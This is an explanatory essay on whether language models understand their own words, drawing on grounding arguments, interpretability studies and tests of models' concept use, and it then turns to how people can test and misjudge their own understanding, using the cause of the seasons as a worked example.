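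The resemblance is much weaker for longer texts. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that damaging selected parts of a model produced more aphasia-like results than doing the same amount of damage at random. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes damage that made a model tell the story of Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, like someone with a particular type of aphasia. But on other tasks, the same damage produced that type in only 1 of 184 answers.

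*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) compares the symptoms of damaged language models with those in human speech samples, most of which came from people with aphasia. The models got stuck repeating themselves in 43.4% of responses, compared with 10.9% of the human samples. Empty speech, which is typical of Wernicke's aphasia, appeared in 14.1% of the human samples but only 0.2% of the models' responses. In a smaller set of texts, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did.

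Experiments on damaged models can't show whether an undamaged one understands what it writes. Undamaged models don't write like people with Wernicke's aphasia, who often have something to say but can't find the words for it. Sceptics suspect language models of nearly the opposite problem, finding the right words while having nothing to say.

Geschwind's patient fits that suspicion better, but she could only finish phrases she had heard, while language models answer questions that nobody has asked before. Hanson's students may be the most useful comparison. They write well about familiar questions, and their teacher can't tell from the essays alone which of them have understood. The teacher can find out by asking a question where the usual associations lead to the wrong answer, and the same kind of question can test a language model.

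## Whether systems trained to continue text understand what they write

Some critics think no question of this kind could show that a language model understands its own words. They argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the words are about, however well it answers.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word the learner looks up is defined only by more Chinese words. An English speaker might work out what the words mean by guessing which patterns match things they already have words for, as scholars have done with dead languages, but someone with no first language couldn't do this.

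Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed that some words must connect to things directly, through the senses. A child can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", but only if the child can already recognise horses and stripes by sight.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case about language models in 2020. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting what one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place. It manages small talk well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can answer that it sounds like a great idea, because similar replies have followed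 similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

The octopus story supports two claims. The first is a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when the answer depends on what things are like. Bender and Koller tried the plea about the bear on GPT-2, which gave no sensible advice. Current models answer it sensibly. A defender of the argument can reply that these models were trained on a great deal of text about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. But that would mean the octopus failed because it had too little text.

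The other claim is that even a helpful reply would mean nothing to the octopus. Bender and Koller take meaning to be the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, and they argue that a learner given only the words can't discover this link. Good answers can't refute that claim, because it concerns whether the octopus understands the answers it gives.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, for example, could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still referred to elms when he said "elm" because he had learned the word in a community where some people could tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the texts a model learns from have a similar history, since people used "elm" in them to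 write about actual elms. That may be enough for the model's word "elm" to refer to elms too.

If this is right, a model's words are about something. But Putnam could refer to elms even though he knew very little about them, so a speaker can refer to a thing while understanding almost nothing about it. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the reply suggests that a model can have the right history, but leaves open whether it has the right abilities or internal structure.

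Harnad's argument also applies less well to current systems, because many of them no longer learn from text alone. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that many of the most powerful models also process images, audio or even video. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which a program called a harness passes a model's output to tools and feeds the results back. A model in such a harness can write code, run it, and use the error message to fix it if it fails. Whether an error message counts as contact with the world in Harnad's sense is debatable, but a dictionary provides no such feedback.

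Some mistakes by older models look like those of a learner who has never seen anything. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 stories in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often gave the same answer. Keller and Eisenmann report that other researchers later found that many such mistakes disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. The model had apparently not connected "transparent" with seeing, much as Harnad would expect, but a little more text was enough to make the connection.

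### What current systems can do

In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. With 100 choices there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Computer scientists knew methods faster than trying them all, but their running time still grew exponentially with the number of choices. Many assumed that no method could avoid this, and they built other results on that assumption. The new algorithm shows that they were wrong, and an internal Claude model found its core with no human input.

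Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports another success, in which about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, and a computer then checked their proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

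These results rule out the idea that such systems can only repeat what people have written. Nobody had published such a fast algorithm for 3-SAT when the Claude model found the core of one, and a system that only passed on the prevailing view would have said that such an algorithm probably didn't exist. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says that people who call a model "just autocomplete" confuse the goal of its first training with what the finished system does. Keller and Eisenmann likewise reject the idea that a simple training goal implies a simple kind of thinking. Natural selection favours only reproduction, but that doesn't mean people think only about reproduction.

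On the ability account, it is hard to deny that a system understands some mathematics if it can find new proofs, explain them and identify which steps would fail under different assumptions. Ryle's drunk chess player made one good move by luck, but luck doesn't produce a series of correct proofs. This doesn't show that the system understands patients or poems, which an ability theorist would want to test separately.

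It can also be unclear what has the ability. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model alone, a model with tools, and a larger system of several models, tools or people. If thousands of agents try out ideas and a proof checker rejects the failures, the whole system can prove a theorem that no single model in it could, just as a scientific community can understand something that none of its members fully understands.

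For the structure account, the proofs are strong evidence that something inside these systems works more generally than a table of answers, but they don't show what it is. For the experience account, they leave the question open, since a system could presumably prove a theorem without experiencing anything.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly has some reason to think that the student could recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked whether the same inference holds for models. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if a person can answer them all correctly only by understanding the concept. Keystones work because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both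 the definition and the examples wrong. If models misunderstand in other ways, they could pass the keystone without having the concept. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

They had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use it:

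| Task | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
| --- | --- |
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. It then completed such a poem with "soft" where the scheme required a rhyme for "out". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

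Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give this combination of answers. That may be true of the poem, but people often define a concept correctly and then misapply it, as the Berkeley physics students did with acceleration. The researchers support their claim with examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. Testing people on the same tasks would provide stronger evidence.

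A second test compared each model only with itself. The model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, did so 2% of the time or less. But DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so a model can be consistent and still misapply a concept.

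In a third test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't show how often current models fail. The warning that a model can pass an exam without having the concept doesn't depend on those rates, and it applies equally to GPT-4's mark on the bar exam.

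### Explanations that don't guide actions

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on two tasks where, unlike in rhyming or defining words, success depends on how a computer behaves. In one, the model tried to speed up small programs by choosing among 12 adjustments, with only rough measurements of what the processor was doing. In the other, it tried to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by changing one of 24 settings, and could see in detail how the training was going. In each round, the model said what it thought the problem was, made a change and saw the result.

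Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if the result improved, and an explanation as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training the network | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model wrote that its change would help the processor find data in its fast memory more often. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the processor still failed to find data there about 22% of the time. For the network, the model correctly attributed the unstable training to a change of training method, but its remedy didn't work, and the network's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

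The explanations read equally well whether they were right or wrong. Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions didn't result from its explanations, and that understanding requires a correct explanation and an action taken because of it. The model always produces an explanation but may not act on it, unlike an experienced craftsman, who may act well without being able to say why.

The second row of the table is less strange than it looks. Doctors often diagnose diseases they can't cure, and nobody takes this to mean they don't understand those diseases. The first row is more worrying, but as Chacón Sartori admits, a rough measurement can stay the same even when the explanation is right. In a follow-up test with the same kind of programs, no more than a third of the actions worked on average, and the paper gives no reason why this is so far below 72%. The exact figures deserve little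 weight, but the examples are good reason not to treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the explainer knew why the advice worked.

### A board, a circle and a street map

Researchers can also look for understanding inside a model. A well-known example from 2023 involves Othello, a game in which two players trap and flip each other's discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves, without ever giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, even when they had left large parts of the game out of its training. Freeborn describes how they checked whether it was keeping track of the board:

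1. They trained a second network, called a probe, to work out the board from the model's internal activity. At best, it got only about 2% of the squares wrong. Probes of the same kind failed on a model with random settings.
2. They altered the model's internal activity so that the probe found a slightly different board, and left the list of moves unchanged. The model now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it.

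Freeborn points out that the first step shows only that the information is in the model, while the second is evidence that the model uses it. A pupil who recites the rule for carrying but doesn't use it when adding would pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

A network can also replace a table with a rule. Freeborn trained one to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The network trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of those right and most of the others wrong, as if it had memorised a table. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

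Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that a similar network treated each number as a fraction of a turn around a circle. Adding 110 and 5 means turning 110/113 of the way round and then another 5/113, which makes one full turn plus 2/113, so the answer is 2. In Chen and colleagues' terms, LOOK-UP had become something like EQUATION, with no change in the task or the data.

Large models can have general methods of this kind too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a study in which a version of Llama had to name the month eight months after June. The model turned June into 6, added 8 to get 14, and turned 14 into February. For the addition, it used the same 28 artificial neurons it used for ordinary sums.

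A study of taxi routes, however, seemed to show that a model can predict legal turns without learning the street map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. Nearly all its turns were legal, but the map they reconstructed from its routes was impossible, with some streets pointing the wrong way and some routes jumping over the streets in between. The model also did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the real street map.

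Queloz and Beckmann describe a forthcoming analysis, in which both took part, that found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the same model. The mistakes came from a later step. On unusual journeys the model represented the taxi's position too weakly, so it sometimes lost track of the taxi and chose an illegal turn. If they are right, Vafa and colleagues correctly found that the routes were unreliable but should not have inferred that there was no map.

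### The relay jury

Queloz and Beckmann think that people get such cases wrong because they expect to find understanding in a single place. They ask readers to imagine a jury whose panel is replaced every morning. Each new panel reads some of the notes that earlier panels left on a table and adds its own. Some jurors are experts in something relevant, while others judge witnesses by their manner or count how often a name comes up. Nobody is in charge, and no juror grasps the whole case, but the jury has to give one verdict on the last day.

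A language model works in a similar way. Its layers correspond to the daily panels, and its shared internal state corresponds to the notes on the table. Each layer reads from that state and adds to it. The verdict corresponds to the next piece of text. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement polyphony, which echoes the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky's novels, where many independent voices speak and no single authorial view governs them.

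When one version of Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of it estimates that the answer is around 92, and another computes that its last digit is 5. Together these give 95, though neither would be enough alone. Asked how it did the sum, the model describes carrying the one. In GPT-2, by contrast, researchers who searched twenty times for the part responsible for a certain task found many different parts, with little overlap, that could each do the whole task.

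A worse method can also override a sound one. In one study, part of a model correctly determined whether an argument was valid, but other parts responded to whether it was believable. This made the model more likely to reject a valid argument if its conclusion was unbelievable, such as that some apples are institutions. A bad method can also go unnoticed for a long time. Another model did well at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, partly because certain actors' names tended to appear in one kind or the other. Swapping the names often changed its classifications.

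A wrong answer can thus have several causes. The model may lack a good method, or it may have one but not use it, apply it to the wrong facts, run out of time to finish it, or have its result overridden by another process. Queloz and Beckmann apply this to the failed rhyme. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the mistake, so it had some relevant ability, but that ability didn't control what it wrote. We can't tell from its answers alone whether the part that should have chosen the rhyme was missing, inactive or overridden.

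Shortcuts are also harder to interpret in a model than in a pupil. A teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" rightly doubts that the pupil understands the problem. Claude's rough estimate of 92 is also a shortcut, but it is part of a method that gives the right answer.

### The doctor's problem

Some people who would rather not ask whether models understand anything care only whether the output is good. Others, whom Queloz and Beckmann call deflationists, say that models only multiply numbers or match patterns. Queloz and Beckmann answer both groups with the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case, gets an unexpected diagnosis, and has to decide whether to trust it.

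Knowing that the model multiplies numbers doesn't help a doctor judge its diagnosis, because it does so whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. A score of 95% on a medical test isn't enough either, since the model may still be wrong about this patient. She could look at how the model has done on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which she is still trying to find out.

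So she has to ask how the model produced its answer. She might ask whether the answer depends on what causes the disease, whether it would stay the same if irrelevant details changed, or whether it fits the model's answers about treatment. Philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that any vocabulary that can pick out the trustworthy answers reintroduces the concept of understanding under another name.

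Researchers at Anthropic described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of the abdomen, and had the model say which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced this answer through internal activity that represented preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that fits all these signs. When they suppressed that activity, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a problem with the bile ducts. So the model apparently used a representation of the likely diagnosis to choose the symptom, rather than just picking words that often occur with those in the description. This gives a doctor some reason to trust the model on similar cases, though not on medicine in general.

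### Sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann turn this into a definition. They call circuitry sound if its parts and connections correspond to the things that matter in the subject and to how those things depend on each other, so that it would reliably give correct answers over some range of cases if nothing interfered. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if sound circuitry is present, becomes active, is applied correctly and controls the output. The circuitry may differ from case to case, and it may consist of several parts that work only in combination.

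They also separate the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold is how reliably it governs what the model does. If the taxi model has an accurate map that it often can't use, its understanding has some depth but a weak hold. A model with a few crude rules that it always follows would have a strong hold but little depth. Both might make the same number of mistakes, but they would need different fixes.

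This is a structure account that also requires the structure to control what the system does, a condition made necessary by the idle carrying rule. It is much harder to apply than an exam, because most of the evidence comes from small models and nobody can fully trace how a large one works. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people who can't inspect a model's internals test it on unfamiliar cases, changing details that shouldn't matter and then details that should, which is the same test an ability theorist would recommend.

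### Freeborn's fractured understanding

Freeborn also looks for an internal model that tracks real regularities, but is more pessimistic. Networks that play Othello or add numbers have such a model. However, Freeborn thinks neural networks usually understand things in disconnected pieces, and calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, and a patchwork of local rules is often the easiest way to produce them.

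Freeborn illustrates this with Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which Johannes Kepler used to discover that the planet's orbit is an ellipse. One system learned to predict where Mars would appear in the sky on a given date. It fitted the positions and their repeating pattern well, but contained nothing about an orbit. Another system had to fit an ellipse around the sun, and estimated the orbit's eccentricity, or departure from a circle, as 0.096, compared with the modern figure of about 0.093. The second system understood more about Mars, but only because Freeborn had given it Kepler's main idea.

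Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. Having several routes to an answer can be a strength, since one can take over when another fails. They seem right that the number of routes doesn't matter when we are deciding whether to trust an answer to a familiar kind of question. Freeborn worries about unfamiliar questions. Some language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb that each work only for certain numbers, whereas a pupil who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length.

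Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise two questions, whether they understand language and whether this gives them an understanding of the world that people use language to describe. The Othello model learned to represent the board from lists of moves, which shows that the first kind of understanding can lead to the second in a tiny world. It doesn't show how often larger models manage this with economies or diseases.

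### The best reply for a deflationist

A deflationist can accept all these findings and still refuse to call this understanding. A calculator has circuitry that corresponds to the rules of addition and controls the display, but few people would say it understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that it does understand addition, only very narrowly, or that their definition is meant just for systems like language models. The first reply is hard to believe. The second needs a reason why the same arrangement should count as understanding in one machine but not another.

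The deflationist can add that the word "understanding" misleads people. If a doctor hears that a colleague understands preeclampsia, she will expect the colleague to be able to recognise, explain and treat it. Queloz and Beckmann themselves say that such expectations are unsafe with models. It might be better to tell her that the model is reliable on cases like this one, and that researchers have checked why. That would give her what she needs without encouraging her to expect more. This reply is better than the old complaint that models only predict text, because it doesn't depend on how they were trained.

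A system that can prove new theorems is very different from a calculator, which can't explain a sum, find a pupil's mistake or adapt carrying to hours and minutes. If a language model can do all this reliably, the deflationist has to say what it still lacks. If the answer is conscious experience, the deflationist has adopted part of the experience account, and evidence about circuits or proofs can't settle the matter alone. If the answer is contact with the world, cameras and tools may provide some of it. If the answer is that the model lacks nothing but still shouldn't be said to "understand", the two sides disagree only about the word.

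## How a person can tell whether they understand what they are saying

People can look into their own minds, so it seems easier for them to check whether they understand their own words than for researchers to find out what a language model understands. Researchers have to question the model or trace its internal activity. In a passage that Grimm quotes, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski writes that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". On this view, to understand something is to see how pieces of information fit together, and people can hardly see a connection that is hidden from them. Knowledge also depends on facts outside the mind, so people may know something without being able to tell that they know it.

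### Whether understanding is open to view

Grimm's main counterexample is a person who finds the refrigerator unplugged and wrongly concludes that this is why it stopped. Grimm argues that nobody can confirm even the general point that refrigerators depend on electricity just by reflecting, because it is also a claim about how the world works. He accepts that people may be able to tell by reflecting whether they understand a concept, as Zagzebski describes.

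The refrigerator example shows that people who think they understand may be wrong, but Zagzebski's sentence rules out the reverse, that people may understand without noticing it. Alice, who proved Pythagoras's theorem while feeling as lost as ever, is a better counterexample. In *Understanding and Transparency*, Grimm (2015) adds the case of infants. In experiments by Susan Carey and colleagues, infants of seven to ten months saw a beanbag fly out from behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the infants looked longer if nobody was there. Grimm thinks they understood that someone must have thrown the bag, although they couldn't reflect on this or put it into words.

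Duncan Pritchard claims, more modestly, that people who understand something can find grounds for it when they reflect. A worker who sorts chicks by sex may reliably know which ones are male without being able to say how. But someone who understands why a cup spilled can point to the knee that nudged the table. Infants can't do this, so Grimm rejects Pritchard's claim too. His objection matters less to a speaker who is wondering about their own words, since the speaker can reflect. The speaker still needs to know how much they can learn by reflecting.

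According to Grimm, a person can't tell by reflecting whether they are right. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 82 of 100 patients recovered on one drug and 67 of 100 on another. A doctor concludes that the first drug works better. But 80 of the patients on the first drug had a mild form of the disease, compared with 20 of those on the second. Among mild cases, 90% recovered on the first drug and 95% on the second. Among severe cases, 50% recovered on the first and 60% on the second. The second drug did better with both kinds of patient. The doctor can see by reflecting that the conclusion is reasonable if the two groups were alike, but not whether they were alike.

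*Understanding, Problem-Solving, and Conscious Reflection* defends Zagzebski by requiring only that understanding be accessible to reflection. It argues that understanding something solves a problem, and that anyone who solves a hard problem has to think about how best to do it. This is plausible, but the person with the refrigerator also thought about how to find the fault. Reflection can show people how they seem to have reached a conclusion, though not that the conclusion is true. It can also show them that they never reasoned about it, as Liza realised when Hammer asked her whether the physics of circular motion made sense.

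### Confident reports about one's own mind

People can also be wrong about how they reached a conclusion. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their more complex mental processes. In its best-known example, shoppers compared identical stockings laid out in a row and chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned the position of the stockings.

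*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who think this case discredits introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. One could say, for example, that a shopper correctly reported that one pair felt softer but had no way of knowing that its position made it feel softer. This seems fair, but it doesn't help a speaker much, since "I said that because I understand it" is a claim about what produced the words, which is the kind of claim the shoppers got wrong.

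In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People detected at most 26% of the swaps, even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a detection rate of 27.5% in a later experiment with 80 people. One person who had received the wrong face said the choice had been easier because the woman in the photograph looked "much more alive". People's reasons for choosing the swapped faces were about as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for their real choices.

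Psychologists call this choice blindness, and how often it happens depends on the experiment. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 40.5% of 264 changes to their answers. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, they detected 34% of swaps when the faces were neutral but only 18% when they were sad. Detection also depends on when the experimenter asks. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* pointed out about 10% of the changes at the time, but the detection rate was over 50% when they were asked afterwards.

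Some people therefore probably notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) by measuring the pupils of 64 people, since pupils widen when someone is surprised. Participants' pupils widened more when they saw the wrong picture, whether or not they mentioned the swap. A wide pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed the swap, but participants also said afterwards that they had noticed swaps they hadn't reported. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are less blind to their own choices than earlier experiments suggested.

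If so, some participants knew that they were making up reasons, and the experiments are weaker evidence about introspection than they seemed. They still show how easily people can produce a sensible reason when asked. Being able to say immediately why you believe something therefore doesn't prove that the reason you give is what convinced you.

People may be able to learn to recognise the feeling of real understanding, but one person's experience is a good reason not to rely on a feeling from one subject when talking about another. The forum post *What does it feel like to understand?* describes a puzzle about how an empty cube moves when someone removes one side and air rushes in. The writer felt sure of knowing the answer but couldn't produce it. Hours later, the writer remembered how a hand pump's handle snaps back when someone pulls it out and lets go, and the answer suddenly seemed inevitable.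 Understanding a mathematical proof later felt quite different. The writer concludes that a great mathematician may recognise confusion in mathematics immediately but miss it when thinking about society.

### The teacher's password

In *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a way of speaking that can pass for understanding even to the speaker. A student touches a metal plate beside a hot radiator and finds that the side facing the radiator is cooler than the far side. When the teacher asks why, the student suggests, "Because of heat conduction?", since the teacher has often talked about heat conduction that term. Yudkowsky thinks the student has no real belief about the plate and is only guessing which words the teacher wants, as one might guess a password.

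In Yudkowsky's version of the story in another essay, the teacher had turned the plate around just before the students came in. "Heat conduction" would have sounded at least as good an explanation if the near side had been warmer. The student who said it therefore had no reason to expect one result over the other, or to be suspicious when the plate was the wrong way round.

A student can learn passwords without meaning to cheat. Yudkowsky had known since childhood that light is made of waves, but he realised only after working through the mathematics of waves that he had never known what physicists meant by "waves". A password comes to mind easily and has earned praise before, so it gives the speaker some of the same cues as something they understand.

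Many people learned at school to say that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, but don't understand why it does. The statement is true, so they can't find out whether they understand it by checking it in a book. They can find out more by trying to use it.

### Restating and explaining

To check whether they understand that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, a speaker can start by explaining it without the words "tilt", "axis" and "seasons". They might say that the Earth spins like a leaning top and always leans the same way as it goes round the sun, so the northern half leans towards the sun for part of the year, when it is warmer, and away from it for another part. Someone who can say this has connected the sentence with other things they know. But a speaker can also avoid the three words just by substituting synonyms, as in "the planet's slant produces summer and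 winter", or by reciting a paraphrase they have memorised.

A harder test is to explain the sentence step by step:

1. The Earth's axis leans about 23.4 degrees from upright, compared with the plane of its orbit, and points in the same direction in space all year.
2. In June the northern end leans towards the sun. In December the Earth is on the other side of the sun, so the same end leans away.
3. When the northern end leans towards the sun, the sun climbs higher in the northern sky. Its light then falls more directly and spreads over less ground, and the days are longer.
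4. The ground takes in more heat each day, and the weather becomes warmer.

Someone who jumps from the second step to the fourth hasn't said why leaning should make a difference. As with the zip, people may not notice this gap until they try to explain.

The third step can be made more exact. At 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Madrid, the height of the noon sun is

- 90 − 40 + 23.4 = 73.4 degrees in late June
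- 90 − 40 − 23.4 = 26.6 degrees in late December.

The sunlight that reaches each square metre of level ground, leaving out what the air absorbs, is proportional to the sine of this height. The sine is 0.96 in June and 0.45 in December, so the ground gets more than twice as much sunlight at noon in June. June also has about 15 hours of daylight, compared with a little over 9 in December.

An explanation like this shows that the speaker has no obvious gaps, unless they learned the steps from a textbook. The test can also be unfair to people with practical skill. A builder may know how far an awning should stick out to shade a south-facing window in June and let the sun in during December. The builder understands how the sun's path changes over the year, even if they can't say what the Earth is doing to cause it. Grimm says cooks can understand that onions are making their eyes water without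 knowing any chemistry. In both cases, the speaker should ask which question they can't answer before concluding that they understand nothing.

### Changing the facts

In the third test, the speaker asks a what-if question, such as what would happen if the Earth had no tilt. At 40 degrees north, the noon sun would stand 50 degrees above the horizon all year, and every day would have about 12 hours of daylight. There would be almost no seasons, but the equator would still be hotter than the poles. Someone who thinks places are hot or cold because of the tilt might get that last point wrong.

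Someone who has only learned a sentence explaining the seasons may not know what the seasons depend on. Asking what would happen if Earth had no tilt can test this, but teachers often ask that question, so people can easily memorize "no tilt, no seasons" too. A less common question is better, such as what would happen if the tilt were twice as large. The noon sun at 40 degrees north would then be only about 3 degrees above the horizon in late December, and winters would be much colder.

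The fourth test is to apply the idea to a new case, such as the southern hemisphere. When the northern end of the axis leans away from the sun, the southern end leans towards it, so December is summer in Australia. This rules out the common belief that summer comes when the whole Earth is nearer the sun, because both hemispheres would then have summer at the same time. But most people already know that Australians celebrate Christmas in summer, so they can give the right answer without using the tilt.

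Mars is less familiar. Its axis leans about 25 degrees, so we should expect seasons like ours. But its orbit is much less circular than the Earth's, and it gets about 45% more sunlight at its nearest point to the sun than at its furthest. It is nearest the sun shortly before midsummer in its southern hemisphere, which makes southern summers hotter than northern ones. Someone who has learned that distance has nothing to do with seasons will get this wrong. Someone who doesn't know the shape of Mars's orbit will also get it wrong, but this only shows they lack a fact about Mars.

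### False versions and predictions

In the fifth test, the speaker looks for the error in a plausible but false version, for example, that the tilt causes the seasons by bringing the northern hemisphere closer to the sun in June. Someone who believes this can say the original sentence sincerely, and can correctly answer that there would be no seasons without a tilt and that the southern hemisphere has winter in June.

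The Earth is nearest the sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter, which shows that explaining the seasons by distance is a mistake. The Earth is then about 147 million kilometres from the sun, compared with 152 million in early July. In June the tilt brings the North Pole only about 5,000 kilometres closer to the sun than the South Pole. If distance mattered most, the difference of 5 million kilometres would easily outweigh this, and January would be hot everywhere.

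Someone who understands the seasons can explain why January is cold in Madrid even though the Earth is nearest the sun then. The Earth as a whole gets about 7% more sunlight in early January than in early July, but this is much too little to make up for the low sun and short days. They may also wonder why the Earth is nearest the sun in January. The date has nothing to do with the tilt. The direction in which the Earth's axis leans and the direction of the orbit's long axis both change very slowly, so in roughly 10,000 years the Earth will be nearest the sun during the northern summer.

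People who spot a false version of an explanation can tell it from the real one, even when the two are similar. But they may only be noticing unfamiliar wording, and a warning that something is wrong makes the error easier to find. This test is also hard to set for oneself, because a speaker who can invent a convincing mistake and say why it is wrong has usually passed already. A friend or a list of common misconceptions can supply the mistake instead.

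The last test is to make a prediction before looking up the answer. For example, the speaker could predict when the noon sun is highest in Quito, which is almost on the equator. The explanation implies March and September, when neither end of the axis leans towards the sun, though many people would say June. The speaker should write the prediction down, because people often misremember their earlier guesses as closer to the truth, as they did about Nixon's trips.

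A surprising prediction that turns out to be right is good evidence of understanding, although the speaker may have been lucky. A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, because the speaker may have been right about one cause and overlooked another. For example, someone who knows that the Earth is nearest the sun in January might predict that southern summers are hotter than northern ones. They are milder on average, mainly because the southern hemisphere has more ocean, and water warms up slowly.

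### Exercises that improve people's judgement

Psychologists have measured whether exercises like these help people judge what they have understood. They usually ask students to read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on all of them. The researchers then look at every pair of texts and check whether the student gave the higher rating to the one on which they scored higher:

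accuracy = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (all these pairs)

Six texts make 15 pairs. A student who puts 10 pairs in the right order and 5 in the wrong order scores (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. Perfect judgement would score 1, and guessing would average 0.

In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (2003), Thiede, Anderson and Therriault divided 66 students into three groups. One group wrote five keywords for each text immediately after reading it, another wrote them after reading all six texts, and the third wrote none. All the students rated their understanding, took a test, and chose which texts to read again before a second test.

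The groups did about equally well on the first test, so writing keywords hadn't noticeably improved their understanding. But the students who wrote keywords after a delay were much better at judging which texts they had understood. They had scored 27% on the texts they chose to reread and 78% on the others. The students who wrote no keywords had scored 44% and 55%, so they often reread texts they knew fairly well and skipped ones they didn't. On new questions in the second test, the delayed group scored 66%, compared with 51% for those who wrote keywords immediately and 55% for those who wrote none.

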